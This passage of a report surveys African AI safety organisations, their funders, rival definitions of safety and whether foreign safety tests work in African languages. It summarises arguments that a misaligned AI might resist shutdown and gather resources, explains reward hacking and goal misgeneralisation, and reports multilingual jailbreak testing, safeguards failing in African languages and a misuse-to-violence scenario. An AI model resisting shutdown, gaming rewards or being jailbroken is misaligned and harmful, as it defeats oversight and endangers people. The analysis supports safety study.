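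Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, supported Abungu's work on a fellowship for students and recent graduates. Open Philanthropy describes the fellowship's subject as effective altruism and longtermism, and limits it to English-speaking Africa. The grant page does not name ILINA, but the fellowship was probably the start of that programme or closely related to it. The language limit is understandable for a small programme with a few mentors, but if other donors do the same, French- and Arabic-speaking researchers will find it harder to enter the field.

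The two funding streams overlap. The University of Cape Town's AI Initiative runs the aid-funded hub and is a partner in the Cooperative AI fellowship. The British government pays for the hub through its foreign ministry and for AI Safety South Africa's research through AISI.

### Do foreign funders set the agenda?

At least one funder, the Cooperative AI Foundation, directed research, in its case for the fellowship in Cape Town. The ten fellows came from eight countries, only two of them African (South Africa and Sudan). According to the appeal to donors, fellows would study topics in line with the foundation's objectives, although donors could, as an exception, sponsor a fellow to work on something else. The fellowship was also meant to inform the research direction of the Cape Town hub, so a foreign foundation's priorities could influence an organisation that it does not fund.

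None of this was hidden, and AI Safety South Africa presumably wanted a fellowship on those topics. It got experienced mentors and a programme it could not have afforded alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation quotes Hyams as saying that the fellowship proved Cape Town could run "world-class programmes". That is a fair answer to doubts about the organisation's competence, but not to the question of who should choose the subjects.

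Elsewhere, the evidence mostly shows that organisations and their funders care about the same things. Groups funded by AI4D tend to write about rights, gender, work and inequality, while those funded by catastrophic-risk donors tend to write about advanced AI. Funders may have caused this difference, but researchers also look for funders who already agree with them. Abungu's research covers legal liability for highly capable AI and the role poorer countries should play in preventing global catastrophes. Someone with those interests would probably apply to Open Philanthropy or Tallinn before applying to an aid agency.

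Funders' choices still matter, though. If ten African groups have ten different ideas about AI safety and foreign donors fund only the three they like, those three groups will hire staff, publish papers and speak at summits. Outsiders may mistake their views for the African position. None of the nine Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluators who made their names public appears to work for an African organisation. They may judge applications well, but they are not well placed to notice a good idea that no applicant has put in terms they recognise.

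ILINA's history suggests that organisations have some freedom after they receive funding. The Open Philanthropy grant was for effective altruism and longtermism, and the ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* still began with the idea that advanced AI could transform the long-term future. The ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, which seems to be more recent, lists African AI policymaking as one of seven areas and invites projects that use data on AI's effects in African countries. This is a real move towards African concerns, but the document also says that this work should guide policymakers in ways "aligned with AI safety objectives", so ILINA has kept its original subject.

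The form of the grants also helps the organisations stay independent. Tallinn's grant to ILINA and Open Philanthropy's to AI Safety South Africa were for general support, which gives an organisation more freedom than a project grant to decide how to spend the money. Funders still have some influence, because an organisation that wants a second grant has a reason to keep doing the kind of work that won the first. ILINA also receives its money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that handles funds for it. This arrangement is common and does not show that the charity directs ILINA's research, but it does make ILINA dependent on another foreign organisation.

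In reply, the organisations stress their own leadership. The Global Center on AI Governance calls itself "rigorous, independent, globally connected". At the launch of the Cape Town hub, the researcher Chinasa Okolo argued that it would let Africans define AI safety for themselves "rather than waiting for external actors" to consider their needs, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*. Research ICT Africa urges Africans not to wait for solutions from richer countries. The funders agree, at least in public, and IDRC says that AI4D enables experts in developing countries to design and lead their own work. These statements appear sincere, but they are weak evidence of independence because a dependent organisation would say much the same.

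Better evidence would be an organisation publishing something its funder disliked and keeping its grant. Jonathan Shock's criticism of the focus on existential risk comes close, since the British government pays for the hub and hosted the summit that did most to establish that focus. But the criticism was probably easy to make at the launch of a programme that the same government wanted to be African-led.

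Money from technology companies raises a more serious problem than aid or philanthropy does. In 2025 Google commissioned the Global Center to write model frameworks for AI testing environments and for cooperation on data protection, along with a training toolkit for African data protection authorities, which regulate Google. Meta commissioned a report on how governments in Africa, the Middle East and Turkey could align their AI rules, and Meta's director of privacy and data policy for the same region sits on the Center's advisory board. The Center discloses all this, but it lists both companies as partners rather than funders.

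The toolkit may be excellent, and an under-resourced regulator might have had no training without it. But such a toolkit could teach a regulator to conduct impact assessments and not to investigate a large platform, and the regulator may never notice the gap because what it learned was still useful. The Center's governance offers limited protection against this, because two of its three directors, Adams and Adeleke, also run it. Its annual report has no section on income and spending, so outsiders cannot tell whether company money is a small or large part of its budget. The Center could easily publish the amounts and say whether a company that commissions a report may ask for changes.

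Foreign funders seem to have a strong influence on which subjects get money and a weaker one on what African researchers conclude about them. This is a form of dependence, but refusing the money would not solve the problem. AI Safety East Africa, which has few funders, could not finish its learners' projects. A mix of funders with different priorities is probably the best protection for now, and the Global Center is better placed in this respect than ILINA or AI Safety South Africa. More money from African governments would also help, although an organisation that depended on it might find it harder to criticise state surveillance.

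### A small field

Several of these organisations have people in common. Gathoni Ireri works for both ILINA and the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*. Five of the Global Center's researchers hold honorary teaching posts at the university. Claude Formanek, a doctoral student there, managed research for the Cooperative AI fellowship and holds a doctoral fellowship from the foundation that helped pay for that programme. Okolo, who spoke in favour of the hub at its launch, had earlier co-written a paper on AI safety with ILINA's Abungu.

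Some overlap is useful. The groups know each other's work, and a student who finishes one programme can easily find the next. AI Safety South Africa says it wants to coordinate responses to AI risk with ILINA, the university and the Global Center, which is much easier when a few people can arrange it among themselves.

It also makes the field fragile, since losing two or three people could set back several organisations at once. Foreign universities already compete for their time. Adams became executive director of a research centre at Cambridge in January 2026, and Adeleke took a post at a Canadian university in August 2025. Both still lead the Global Center, and the appointments may bring it useful contacts, but such a small organisation will be affected if its leaders are busy elsewhere.

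The overlap also affects how much weight to give the research. Much of the argument for African work on AI safety comes from three papers: the 2025 white paper by Segun and colleagues, the 2025 paper by Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, and a 2026 paper on severe AI risk by Ireri and colleagues. Abungu is an author of all three, and four other people are each authors of two. Agreement among the papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent findings would be. The overlap does not make the papers wrong, and the white paper's many authors presumably disagree about some things.

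## What do these organisations mean by AI safety?

Despite their close ties, these organisations do not all mean the same thing by AI safety. Segun and colleagues count almost any serious harm from AI as a safety issue. The ILINA Program mainly wants to prevent catastrophes. Research ICT Africa puts justice first, and some of its researchers think avoiding harm is too low a standard.

### A broad definition

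Segun and colleagues define AI safety as a field that deals with the security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks of frontier AI. They call it socio-technical, meaning that they look at how people and institutions use AI as well as how the technology works. In their 2025 white paper, they sort the risks to Africa into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk, following the 2025 International AI Safety Report.

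Malicious use means deliberately using AI to do harm. For example, a self-described youth organisation tried to influence Ghana's presidential election by using ChatGPT to write comments on its own social media posts. OpenAI banned the organisation's accounts. The case does not show that the comments changed any voter's mind.

A malfunction is a technical failure. During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, for example, Meta's automated moderation failed to flag hate speech and violent posts. Segun and colleagues cite a finding that the company's system also made the opposite error, wrongly flagging posts in the Middle East and North Africa 77% of the time in 2020.

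Systemic risks come from AI's wider effects on society, even when it works as intended. The telecoms company MTN introduced a chatbot called Zigi to answer customers' questions, and Segun and colleagues say this affected how many people worked in its call centres. They give no figure, so this example is weaker than the other two. The worry about jobs is still reasonable, because several English-speaking African countries have spent a decade attracting call-centre and other outsourced office work, which contributes about $200 million to Ghana's economy.

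The full map covers much more, including voice-cloning scams that target mobile money users, terrorist propaganda, dependence on American and Chinese cloud companies, data centres in places short of water, and electronic waste.

This makes the map a good checklist but less useful for setting priorities, because Segun and colleagues do not rank the risks by likelihood or severity. Some of their examples, such as facial recognition cameras and filters for social media posts, fall outside their definition, which covers only frontier AI. The categories also overlap. In Tigray, people spread hate speech, which is malicious use, and Meta's filter missed it, which is a malfunction. A government would have to separate the two before it could decide whom to hold responsible.

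The definition also affects the statistics. Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of 41 African countries (26.8%) showed any activity on AI safety. That figure comes from GIRAI, which treats "safety, accuracy and reliability" as one of 19 areas of responsible AI. A country with strong rules on AI surveillance could therefore count as inactive on safety, even though surveillance is one of the first risks on the white paper's map.

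### The case for putting catastrophe first

In its 2025 research agenda, the ILINA Program described the mission of AI safety as preventing "catastrophic or existential risks". It invited research on how to stop advanced AI from enabling large biological attacks, and on how to make governments in the Global South, a loose term for the world's poorer countries, more concerned about existential risk.

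Why should they be more concerned? Cecil Abungu, ILINA's coordinator, had answered this in a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue roughly as follows:

1. AI companies will probably build "highly capable AI", which can do economically valuable work at least as well as people and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. Abungu and colleagues expected this within five to ten years.
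2. The technology will spread far beyond the countries that build it. In Myanmar, the share of people with internet access rose from under 1% in 2011 to about 44% in 2020, and social media then helped to spread ethnic hatred.
3. Many countries in the Global South have weaknesses that would make the effects worse. These include weak courts and regulators, economies that rely on cheap labour, frequent armed conflict, and high trust in technology.
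4. Highly capable AI could therefore bring these countries deeper poverty, deadlier wars, longer-lasting dictatorships, large-scale manipulation and the further decline of their cultures.
5. Nobody has a reliable way to make the most advanced AI pursue the goals that people intend. A powerful system with the wrong goals might resist being shut down, gather resources and cause mass death, possibly even human extinction.
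6. National regulation would offer limited protection. People could get around a ban with software that hides their location, and the data centres may be in other countries.

Abungu and colleagues conclude that governments in the Global South should try to influence highly capable AI while companies are still developing it. They suggest expert groups on the subject, national policies that address it directly, and coalitions that pressure AI companies and Western governments.

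Progress since 2024 has made the first premise easier to accept. The third premise is stronger for some risks than others. The point about dictatorship is persuasive because about 25 of 45 African countries had experienced one-party or military rule by 1980, and an AI system would be less likely than a soldier to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The evidence on trust is thinner. One of the main surveys covers Brazil, China, India and South Africa, only one of which is in Africa. Abungu and colleagues also do not count China as part of the Global South.

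The fifth premise hardly depends on the third, because human extinction would kill people in rich and poor countries alike. Abungu and colleagues add that mass deaths would be especially unjust in countries that had gained little from the technology. That may be a reason for African governments to care about the risk, but it does not show that they can reduce it.

The conclusion therefore depends on how much influence these governments have. Abungu, Malonza and Adan had already raised this question in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023). The 2024 paper says engagement would make "a significant difference", but gives no example of poorer countries changing what an AI company built. The proposal still seems worth trying, since a study group costs little and the possible harm is enormous. It would be harder to justify if it took a large share of a government's few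 AI specialists away from problems the government could certainly reduce.

### The case for putting justice first

Research ICT Africa's *RIA Just AI Framework of Inquiry* treats justice as the basic quality an AI system must have. Pria Chetty and Araba Sey designed the framework as nine linked inquiries, on subjects from structural inequality to democracy and the environment. By July 2026 researchers had applied it in eighteen conference papers, some on biometrics, health data and labour, according to Research ICT Africa's *New conference proceedings* (2026).

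Kola Ijasan distinguishes justice from fairness in Research ICT Africa's *Beyond fairness* (2026). A fairness test usually checks whether a system treats similar cases alike. Ijasan also asks who developed the system, who owns the infrastructure, who controls the data, who gains, and who has no say. For example, a bank's loan-scoring software might pass a fairness test because it is equally accurate for men and women, even if all the profit and data went abroad. Ijasan would also ask whether anyone should have designed the software in its current form at all.

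This is more a competing standard than a definition of safety. Ijasan says that AI must "do more than avoid harm". A translation tool could be accurate and harmless but still unjust if a company built it from the unpaid work of the language's speakers. Chetty objects to such arrangements in Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026). She wants language communities to own their datasets and "openwashing", in which large companies use open-source licences to get local work for free, to end.

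Justice is harder to test for than accuracy, because two reasonable officials could agree about who profits from a system and still disagree about whether that is just. Research ICT Africa's *Africa Just AI Lab* describes an attempt to make the framework more practical by analysing national AI strategies and holding workshops with governments and civil society. The project began only in October 2025, so it is too early to say whether it will change officials' decisions.

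Liz Orembo works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), she distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when an institution uses the system on people. Her examples of deployment risks are credit scoring that excludes informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot refuse, an automated welfare system with no right of appeal, and medical translation that fails in a language nobody tested.

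Orembo's main argument is that safety rules often assume a "safe background" of working courts, strong data protection authorities, reliable electricity and an active press. In a country with all of these, a journalist may find a problem in a company's transparency report and a regulator may act on it, but elsewhere the same report may change nothing. A model could therefore pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm in a country with weaker institutions.

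This seems right, but "cannot" in her title fits some of her examples better than others. No test of a model will reveal that a welfare office ignores appeals, but a test in the right language could reveal a bad medical translation, so that example shows a gap in current testing. Orembo does not measure how common deployment harms are compared with other harms. She accepts that concerns about frontier models are legitimate, and argues that safety bodies should collect evidence on both those concerns and deployment harms.

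### What safety researchers study

If Orembo is right about the international agenda, published AI safety research should contain little about the people AI affects. Silva and Oduro (2026), who work in Brazil and the United States, tested something close to this in *Whose Safety?*. They asked whether AI safety research deals with racism against Black people.

The study covered the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model first sorted each paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second model read the safety and ethics papers more closely and recorded their methods, evidence, and any mention of race or harm to people. It confirmed 2,182 papers as safety research and 4,226 as ethics research.

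Safety papers grew from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, while roughly 1% drew on evidence from research participants.

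The safety papers rarely mention race partly because of how Silva and Oduro defined safety. They chose a narrow definition, close to the one in AI companies' own safety frameworks, and usually classed work on social bias in language models as ethics. A better test is how researchers describe racial harm wherever they publish. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm as a safety problem, and this count does not depend on how the model classed the papers.

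Some of the race-focused papers found that safety measures do harm. For example, filters for toxic language can work badly for speakers of African American English. The researchers presented these findings as ethics rather than safety, so a safety researcher who read only safety papers might never learn of them.

Silva and Oduro explain the pattern using the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the well-off white man as the model of a human being. On this view, safety researchers see a threat to such people as a catastrophe and harm to Black people as mere bias. The counts fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if safety and ethics researchers had simply divided the work between them. The study covers only titles and abstracts, and leaves out journals, workshops and company reports.

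Only 42 of the 4,226 ethics papers, about 1%, were mainly about the Global South or decolonial perspectives, so the study does not show that ethicists pay much attention to Africa either. The catastrophic risks that concern ILINA also received little attention. Just 28 safety papers were mainly about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deceptive AI or keeping AI under control. Most of the other safety papers were about explaining how models work, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave better.

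### Does a broad definition dilute the term?

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have good reason to be wary of a broad definition. If electronic waste and engineered pandemics both count as AI safety, a government can pass a recycling law and claim to have acted on AI safety. A research centre with this remit would also need experts on labour markets, water, elections and biology, and few African centres could afford them all.

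Ethicists have objected too. EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) describes a June 2025 webinar where Segun presented his map of risks and Jantina de Vries asked whether ethics loses its critical edge when it becomes part of safety. Officials might start to see political problems as technical ones. For instance, if they treat police surveillance as a safety problem, they may look for a more accurate camera instead of asking whether the police should be allowed to track opposition politicians at all.

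Both objections are fair, but they are mostly reasons to specify which harm a project addresses. The ILINA Program does this in its more recent agenda, which has widened to include tests of how people could misuse AI for persuasion, surveillance, censorship, and biological and chemical attacks. In its work on threats to the Global South, ILINA is particularly interested in harms that would not occur without frontier AI, which would exclude many of Orembo's examples.

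### Does a narrow definition leave out present harms?

A definition of AI safety focused on extinction leaves out harms such as unfair loan decisions and lost jobs, usually on purpose. Someone who wants to prevent extinction can argue that data protection authorities, labour unions and human rights groups already deal with those harms, while few people anywhere work on catastrophe. This division of labour is reasonable where those other bodies are strong, but Orembo argues that they are not strong in much of Africa.

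The label "AI safety" also affects which groups get attention. Governments have created safety institutes and an international network for them, and safety research has grown much faster than ethics research. A group that studies wrongful welfare decisions may find it easier to get attention if those decisions count as a safety problem.

The two sides are probably right about different audiences. African governments already discuss near-term harms such as disinformation and bias but say much less about what Iluobe and Selvan call structural risks, so ILINA is right that they neglect the long term. International safety researchers rarely write about harm to particular groups, so Orembo and Silva and Oduro are right about them. An African organisation that speaks to both audiences may need to stress different risks to each.

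### How they would spend the same money

If a donor offered each camp $300,000, about the size of the larger grants in this field, ILINA would probably spend it on people. At the $12,000 stipend listed in Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the money would support 25 fellows before travel costs.

Supporters of the broad definition would probably spend more on evidence and tools. For the Cape Town hub, the University of Cape Town's *Research & Innovation Focus* lists close studies of gender-based violence involving AI, simple software to detect disinformation in African languages, and more computing power for researchers.

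Research ICT Africa would be more likely to pay for work on law and public spending. Its *Just AI* lists two policy briefs from August 2026, one on how government purchasing shuts small African firms out of AI markets and one on governing AI surveillance.

All three camps are interested in surveillance, so it shows how they differ. If a city planned to buy facial recognition cameras, the Cape Town researchers might document whom the cameras harmed. ILINA might test whether a frontier model would let the police follow far more people. Research ICT Africa might question the purchase and ask who would own the footage. All three kinds of work would help the city council, but it would need Research ICT Africa's before it signed the contract.

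### Where they agree

The camps are closer than their definitions suggest. Abungu and Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa both helped write Segun's white paper, whose definition includes existential risk. Five of the six dangers in Abungu's 2024 paper have close counterparts on Segun's map: lost jobs, armed conflict, repression, manipulation and damage to cultures. Abungu is mainly concerned with how more powerful systems would affect these problems.

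Wiaterek and colleagues point out that language models tend to make more false claims in African languages than in English, and treat this as an early sign of the risks of advanced AI. The camps also agree that decisions about AI need more evidence from African settings. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* asks for tests of AI performance that suit local contexts, and Orembo and ILINA want similar work.

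At a webinar in September 2025, Darlington Akogo, of the company minoHealth AI, described how he had prompted an AI agent without safeguards to design toxic substances. Timcke agreed that nobody should neglect this danger, but he also said that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some", according to Research ICT Africa.

They differ more over when to act. Akogo argued that by the time someone misuses AI on a large scale, it may be too late to respond. At Research ICT Africa's 2026 conference, Jonas Kgomo proposed a "redress clause" that would apply only once people could observe a harm in practice. Research ICT Africa's *What does Just AI look like in practice?* (2026) presents this as a way to deal with slow, cumulative harms in countries where institutions have limited capacity.

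Redress and prevention suit different kinds of harm. Redress can help a trader wrongly refused a loan by a scoring system, and a regulator who sees many such cases can order the lender to change the system. But redress would come too late for the victims of an engineered disease. Where the damage would be irreversible, prevention has to come first, even though the evidence will be weaker. For most of the everyday harms on Segun's map, a government can learn from early cases and correct its mistakes if people have somewhere to complain.

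## Do safety tests designed elsewhere work in African conditions?

Companies and public institutes in a few rich countries do most of the safety testing of AI models, and their results seem to hold only partly in Africa. Several studies have found that safeguards work less well in African languages, although the gap is small for some of the best recent models. Nobody appears to have measured whether power cuts, understaffed clinics or weak regulators would turn a model's mistakes into a disaster.

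Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that safety tests designed elsewhere could work in African conditions. Five of the nine authors belong to the ILINA Program, and the paper shares the program's interest in catastrophic risks. They define severe AI risk, propose a way to find such risks, and advise on testing for them. They did not test any models, so the evidence has to come from other studies.

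### The portability gap

Ireri and colleagues use the term "portability gap" for the chance that a test result from one setting will not hold in another. They trace it to two common mistakes. Evaluators may test a model's answers without considering the people, equipment and institutions around it. They may also assume that a system that is safe in one society will be safe in another. For example, a model might rightly advise an American doctor to order a blood test, and give the same advice to a nurse whose clinic has no laboratory.

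The paper includes figures on how much conditions differ. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal health coverage. Only about 1% of the world's health data comes from African countries. These differences already matter because in January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

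Failures can also spread between systems. If a power station stops, the water pumps and hospitals that depend on it may stop too. Ireri and colleagues think AI errors are more dangerous where many essential services are fragile and depend on each other. That is plausible, but fragility may also limit the harm, since a clinic with unreliable power cannot rely heavily on software.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

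Ireri and colleagues treat risk as a combination of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. A hazard is a source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets the danger do harm, and exposure is the extent to which the danger can reach people and systems.

Ireri and colleagues give the example of the global campaign against malaria that the World Health Organization began in 1955. The campaign used much the same strategy everywhere, mainly sustained spraying. It eliminated the disease in many regions but failed in Africa. They say the hazard was the same, but vulnerability and exposure were greater in Africa because health systems were weaker and malaria affected large areas.

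The hazard differed somewhat, because the main African mosquito species spread malaria unusually well. This makes the example more useful for AI, where the hazard can also change with the setting. For example, a model may behave differently when someone writes to it in Hausa.

### How much harm counts as severe?

The paper defines a risk as severe if frontier AI could gravely injure or kill thousands of people, or cause a loss equal to 5% of a country's GDP. Ireri and colleagues based the death threshold on recent atrocities. Attackers killed hundreds of people in about a day in Axum, Ethiopia, in 2020, and at least 3,000 people died over five months after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election. The paper therefore also counts hundreds of deaths within weeks as critical harm. Its final definition leaves this out, so an evaluator who reads only the summary would use a looser standard.

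The economic threshold differs more from existing ones. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses more than $1 billion of property damage. OpenAI and Anthropic, in the framework versions that Ireri and colleagues cite, use hundreds of billions of dollars. The table applies these thresholds to the paper's own GDP figures, with $200 billion standing in for "hundreds of billions":

| | São Tomé and Príncipe | Kenya | United Kingdom |
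|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $822 million | $130 billion | $3.6 trillion |
| 5% of GDP | $41 million | $6.5 billion | $180 billion |
| $1 billion as a share of GDP | 122% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| $200 billion as a share of GDP | 243 times GDP | 154% | 6% |

A disaster could cost São Tomé and Príncipe everything it produces in a year without reaching California's threshold. Kenya would have to lose a year and a half of output to reach the companies' figure of $200 billion. Only the relative threshold reflects whether a country could recover. For Britain, that threshold of 5% of GDP is close to the companies' figure, so the companies seem to have chosen a number that suits a large, rich economy.

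However, the relative threshold of 5% of GDP is stricter than California's $1 billion only for countries with a GDP below $20 billion. Kenya's GDP is well above that, so California's threshold would protect it better. California's law is also stricter on deaths and injuries, because it counts an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, while New York's threshold is 100. An African government could combine the rules by using 5% of GDP or $1 billion, whichever is lower.

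The paper scales its threshold for financial losses to the size of the country, but not its threshold for deaths, so a thousand deaths count the same in São Tomé, with fewer than 300,000 people, as in Nigeria. A loss of 4% of GDP in each of ten neighbouring countries would not meet the threshold. GDP also gives little weight to poor people's losses, because a harvest that is all a family has may be worth very little money. Ireri and colleagues accept that the exact percentage is debatable, and they give no data on how countries recovered from losses of different sizes.

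A relative threshold still seems better than one that most African economies could hardly reach. Its main use is to decide which dangers to study, and a rough number is good enough for that.

### Amplification and suddenness

A harm of this size counts as a severe AI risk only if it also meets two conditions. The first is amplification, which means that the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. The second is suddenness, which means that the harm breaks with what came before and develops too fast for institutions to cope, so a thousand deaths spread over ten years would not qualify.

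Ireri and colleagues set this high threshold to concentrate scarce resources where the risk is greatest, but it excludes much of the harm implied by their own health figures. If an AI tool gave slightly worse advice in 1,000 clinics, the extra deaths would probably occur over several years, and most would look like ordinary deaths. They could still outnumber the deaths from a sudden disaster. Ireri and colleagues would call this a societal impact that needs other methods. Researchers can reasonably divide the work this way, but a health ministry would have to deal with both kinds of harm.

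The framework also assumes that AI makes an existing danger worse. The authors acknowledge that it offers no way to find entirely new dangers.

### Four ways to model a threat

Before choosing a test, an evaluator needs a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong and how. Ireri and colleagues describe four ways to build one.

Reference class forecasting starts with similar events in the past. A researcher might collect cases in which a new technology spread inflammatory messages faster than institutions could respond, see how they usually ended, and adjust for what is new about AI. The method counters wishful thinking but works poorly when there are few similar cases.

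In structured expert elicitation, specialists estimate probabilities, and the estimates of those who did well on questions with known answers get more weight. The paper suggests having AI experts, many of them Western, estimate what models will be able to do, and having African health officials, biosecurity specialists and conflict analysts estimate the local consequences.

In scenario planning, people imagine several plausible futures and check whether a response would work in each. The proposed exercises would include local communities, who may know which services fail first.

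System-theoretic process analysis treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst maps who should notice a problem and step in, then asks what might stop them. For example, if a safety plan relies on a nurse to overrule the software, a lost connection or a very busy shift may prevent the nurse from doing so. Ireri and colleagues therefore recommend systems that fail safely without constant human supervision.

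They then match the methods to five common conditions:

| Condition | Suggested method | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce money | Reference class forecasting and scenario planning | Begin with desk research, and study only the most serious risks in depth |
| Poor connectivity | Scenario planning | Trace how AI affects people who are offline, and hold workshops in person |
| Few experts | Structured expert elicitation | Combine remote AI specialists with local experts in other fields |
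| Weak state | System-theoretic process analysis | Allow for the chance that officials will not act on a warning |
| Conflict | A mixture of methods | Include existing grievances, armed groups and distrust of the security forces |

The advice is sensible for each condition alone, but many countries have several at once. System-theoretic process analysis is expensive and needs an analyst who knows the system well, and a weak state often lacks both. The paper has no worked example, so it is unclear whether two teams using these methods would find the same risks. A small group would probably do best to start with scenario planning and a few local specialists.

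### From a model's failure to mass violence

In several places, Ireri and colleagues describe how AI could contribute to mass violence in a country where many people are offline. Put together, the steps are roughly:

1. A group that wants violence asks a frontier model for material against a rival community. The model should refuse, but its safeguards fail in the local language.
2. The group produces far more material than its own writers could, and adapts it to local ethnic or political divisions.
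3. Radio, text messages and word of mouth carry the material to people who have never used AI.
4. Few listeners can check the claims, because the country has little independent fact-checking.
5. Some people act on existing grievances, and the authorities respond too slowly to stop the attacks.
6. Hundreds of people die within weeks, or thousands within months.

The hazard here is a hostile group with a capable AI model. The vulnerabilities are old grievances, weak fact-checking and a state that is slow to respond. The people exposed are mostly radio listeners, so a test that covered only chatbot users would miss nearly all of them.

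The early steps are realistic, given the altered audio clips that helped inflame tensions around Kenya's 2022 elections. Amplification is much harder to establish. Radio presenters helped to incite the Rwandan genocide in 1994 without any AI, which suggests that access to an audience may matter more than a large supply of text. To call this a severe AI risk, an evaluator would have to show that the violence would have stayed below the threshold without the model. Nobody can test that by experiment, though evaluators might be able to make a rough estimate from past conflicts. An ordinary safety evaluation can check only the first step and part of the second, so people who study conflict would need to assess the rest.

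### Does Africa have its own kinds of misalignment?

In that scenario people misuse a model, whereas in misalignment the model itself pursues something other than what people intended. Ireri and colleagues examine three parts of how developers build a model and conclude that Africa probably could not produce its own kinds of misalignment.

Optimisation, the mathematical process that adjusts a model until it scores well, uses the same mathematics in Lagos as in London. It can lead to reward hacking, in which the model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

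African developers use the same basic model designs as developers elsewhere, and these can fail through goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a wrong goal that happened to match the right one throughout its training.

African data does differ, but the paper treats it as part of the whole range of human behaviour. If a model fails because African users differ from the people in its training data, it has failed to generalise, which could happen anywhere.

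Use in African languages can still expose safety failures that English tests miss. Suppose a model has learned to refuse requests that contain certain English phrases, rather than requests that are harmful. It passes its tests in English because the harmful requests in them contain those phrases. When a user writes in Wolof, the phrases are absent, and the model helps with a request it should have refused.

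The argument about how misalignment arises is convincing, so African researchers do not need a separate theory of misalignment and can adapt existing tests to new languages and settings. But Ireri and colleagues go too far when they suggest that solving these problems in Africa means solving them for everyone. A developer could fix the failure in Wolof by adding Wolof examples to the training data and leave the same flaw in place for speakers of Quechua.

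### What the joint tests found in Kiswahili

Language is the best-measured part of the portability gap. Government bodies from nine members of the institute network, including Kenya, tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The team translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore's institute ran the models, and Kenyan staff judged the answers in Kiswahili.

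Across all the languages, human judges accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. Jailbreaking results were especially poor in Kiswahili, where the judges accepted only about half of the answers from at least one model. Japanese and Korean had the same problem, so it was not specific to African languages. On privacy, results were worse in English than in the other languages.

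The results seem to have depended more on the model than on the language. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. An African ministry could therefore gain a lot by comparing several models before buying one.

The Kenyan judges also found problems that a single score would not show. Models answered Kiswahili questions in English, repeated the prompt, or answered a different question. In one case, a model said it would not reveal a secret word but revealed it.

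Vij and colleagues present the results as indicative. They analysed one run per language and had few judges. Many prompts were translations that kept foreign references, including some to Japanese media figures, so they are a poor guide to the risks in Mombasa. The models tested are also old. In February 2025, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, an account of what appears to be the same exercise.

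A later exercise tested AI agents, which use tools such as email and web browsers to complete tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 79 tasks on types of fraud such as phishing and impersonation. Kenya wrote ten of them. To pass a malicious task, an agent had to refuse it outright. The tools were simulated, so a failed test could not defraud anyone, but this also made the tests less realistic.

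Two of Ireri's co-authors, Stephanie Kasaon and Michael Michie, contributed to both exercises. Kenya at first judged answers and later wrote tasks, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record that it ran the models itself.

### Tests in other African languages

The broadest recent evidence comes from *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a set of safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages, including Amharic and isiZulu, with English versions for comparison. An AI model wrote the prompts about situations in particular African countries, and software translated them. Native speakers checked the translations and labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe.

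Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged how well ten models handled the prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are six of the results for safety:

| Model | African languages | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 42.0 |
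| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 |

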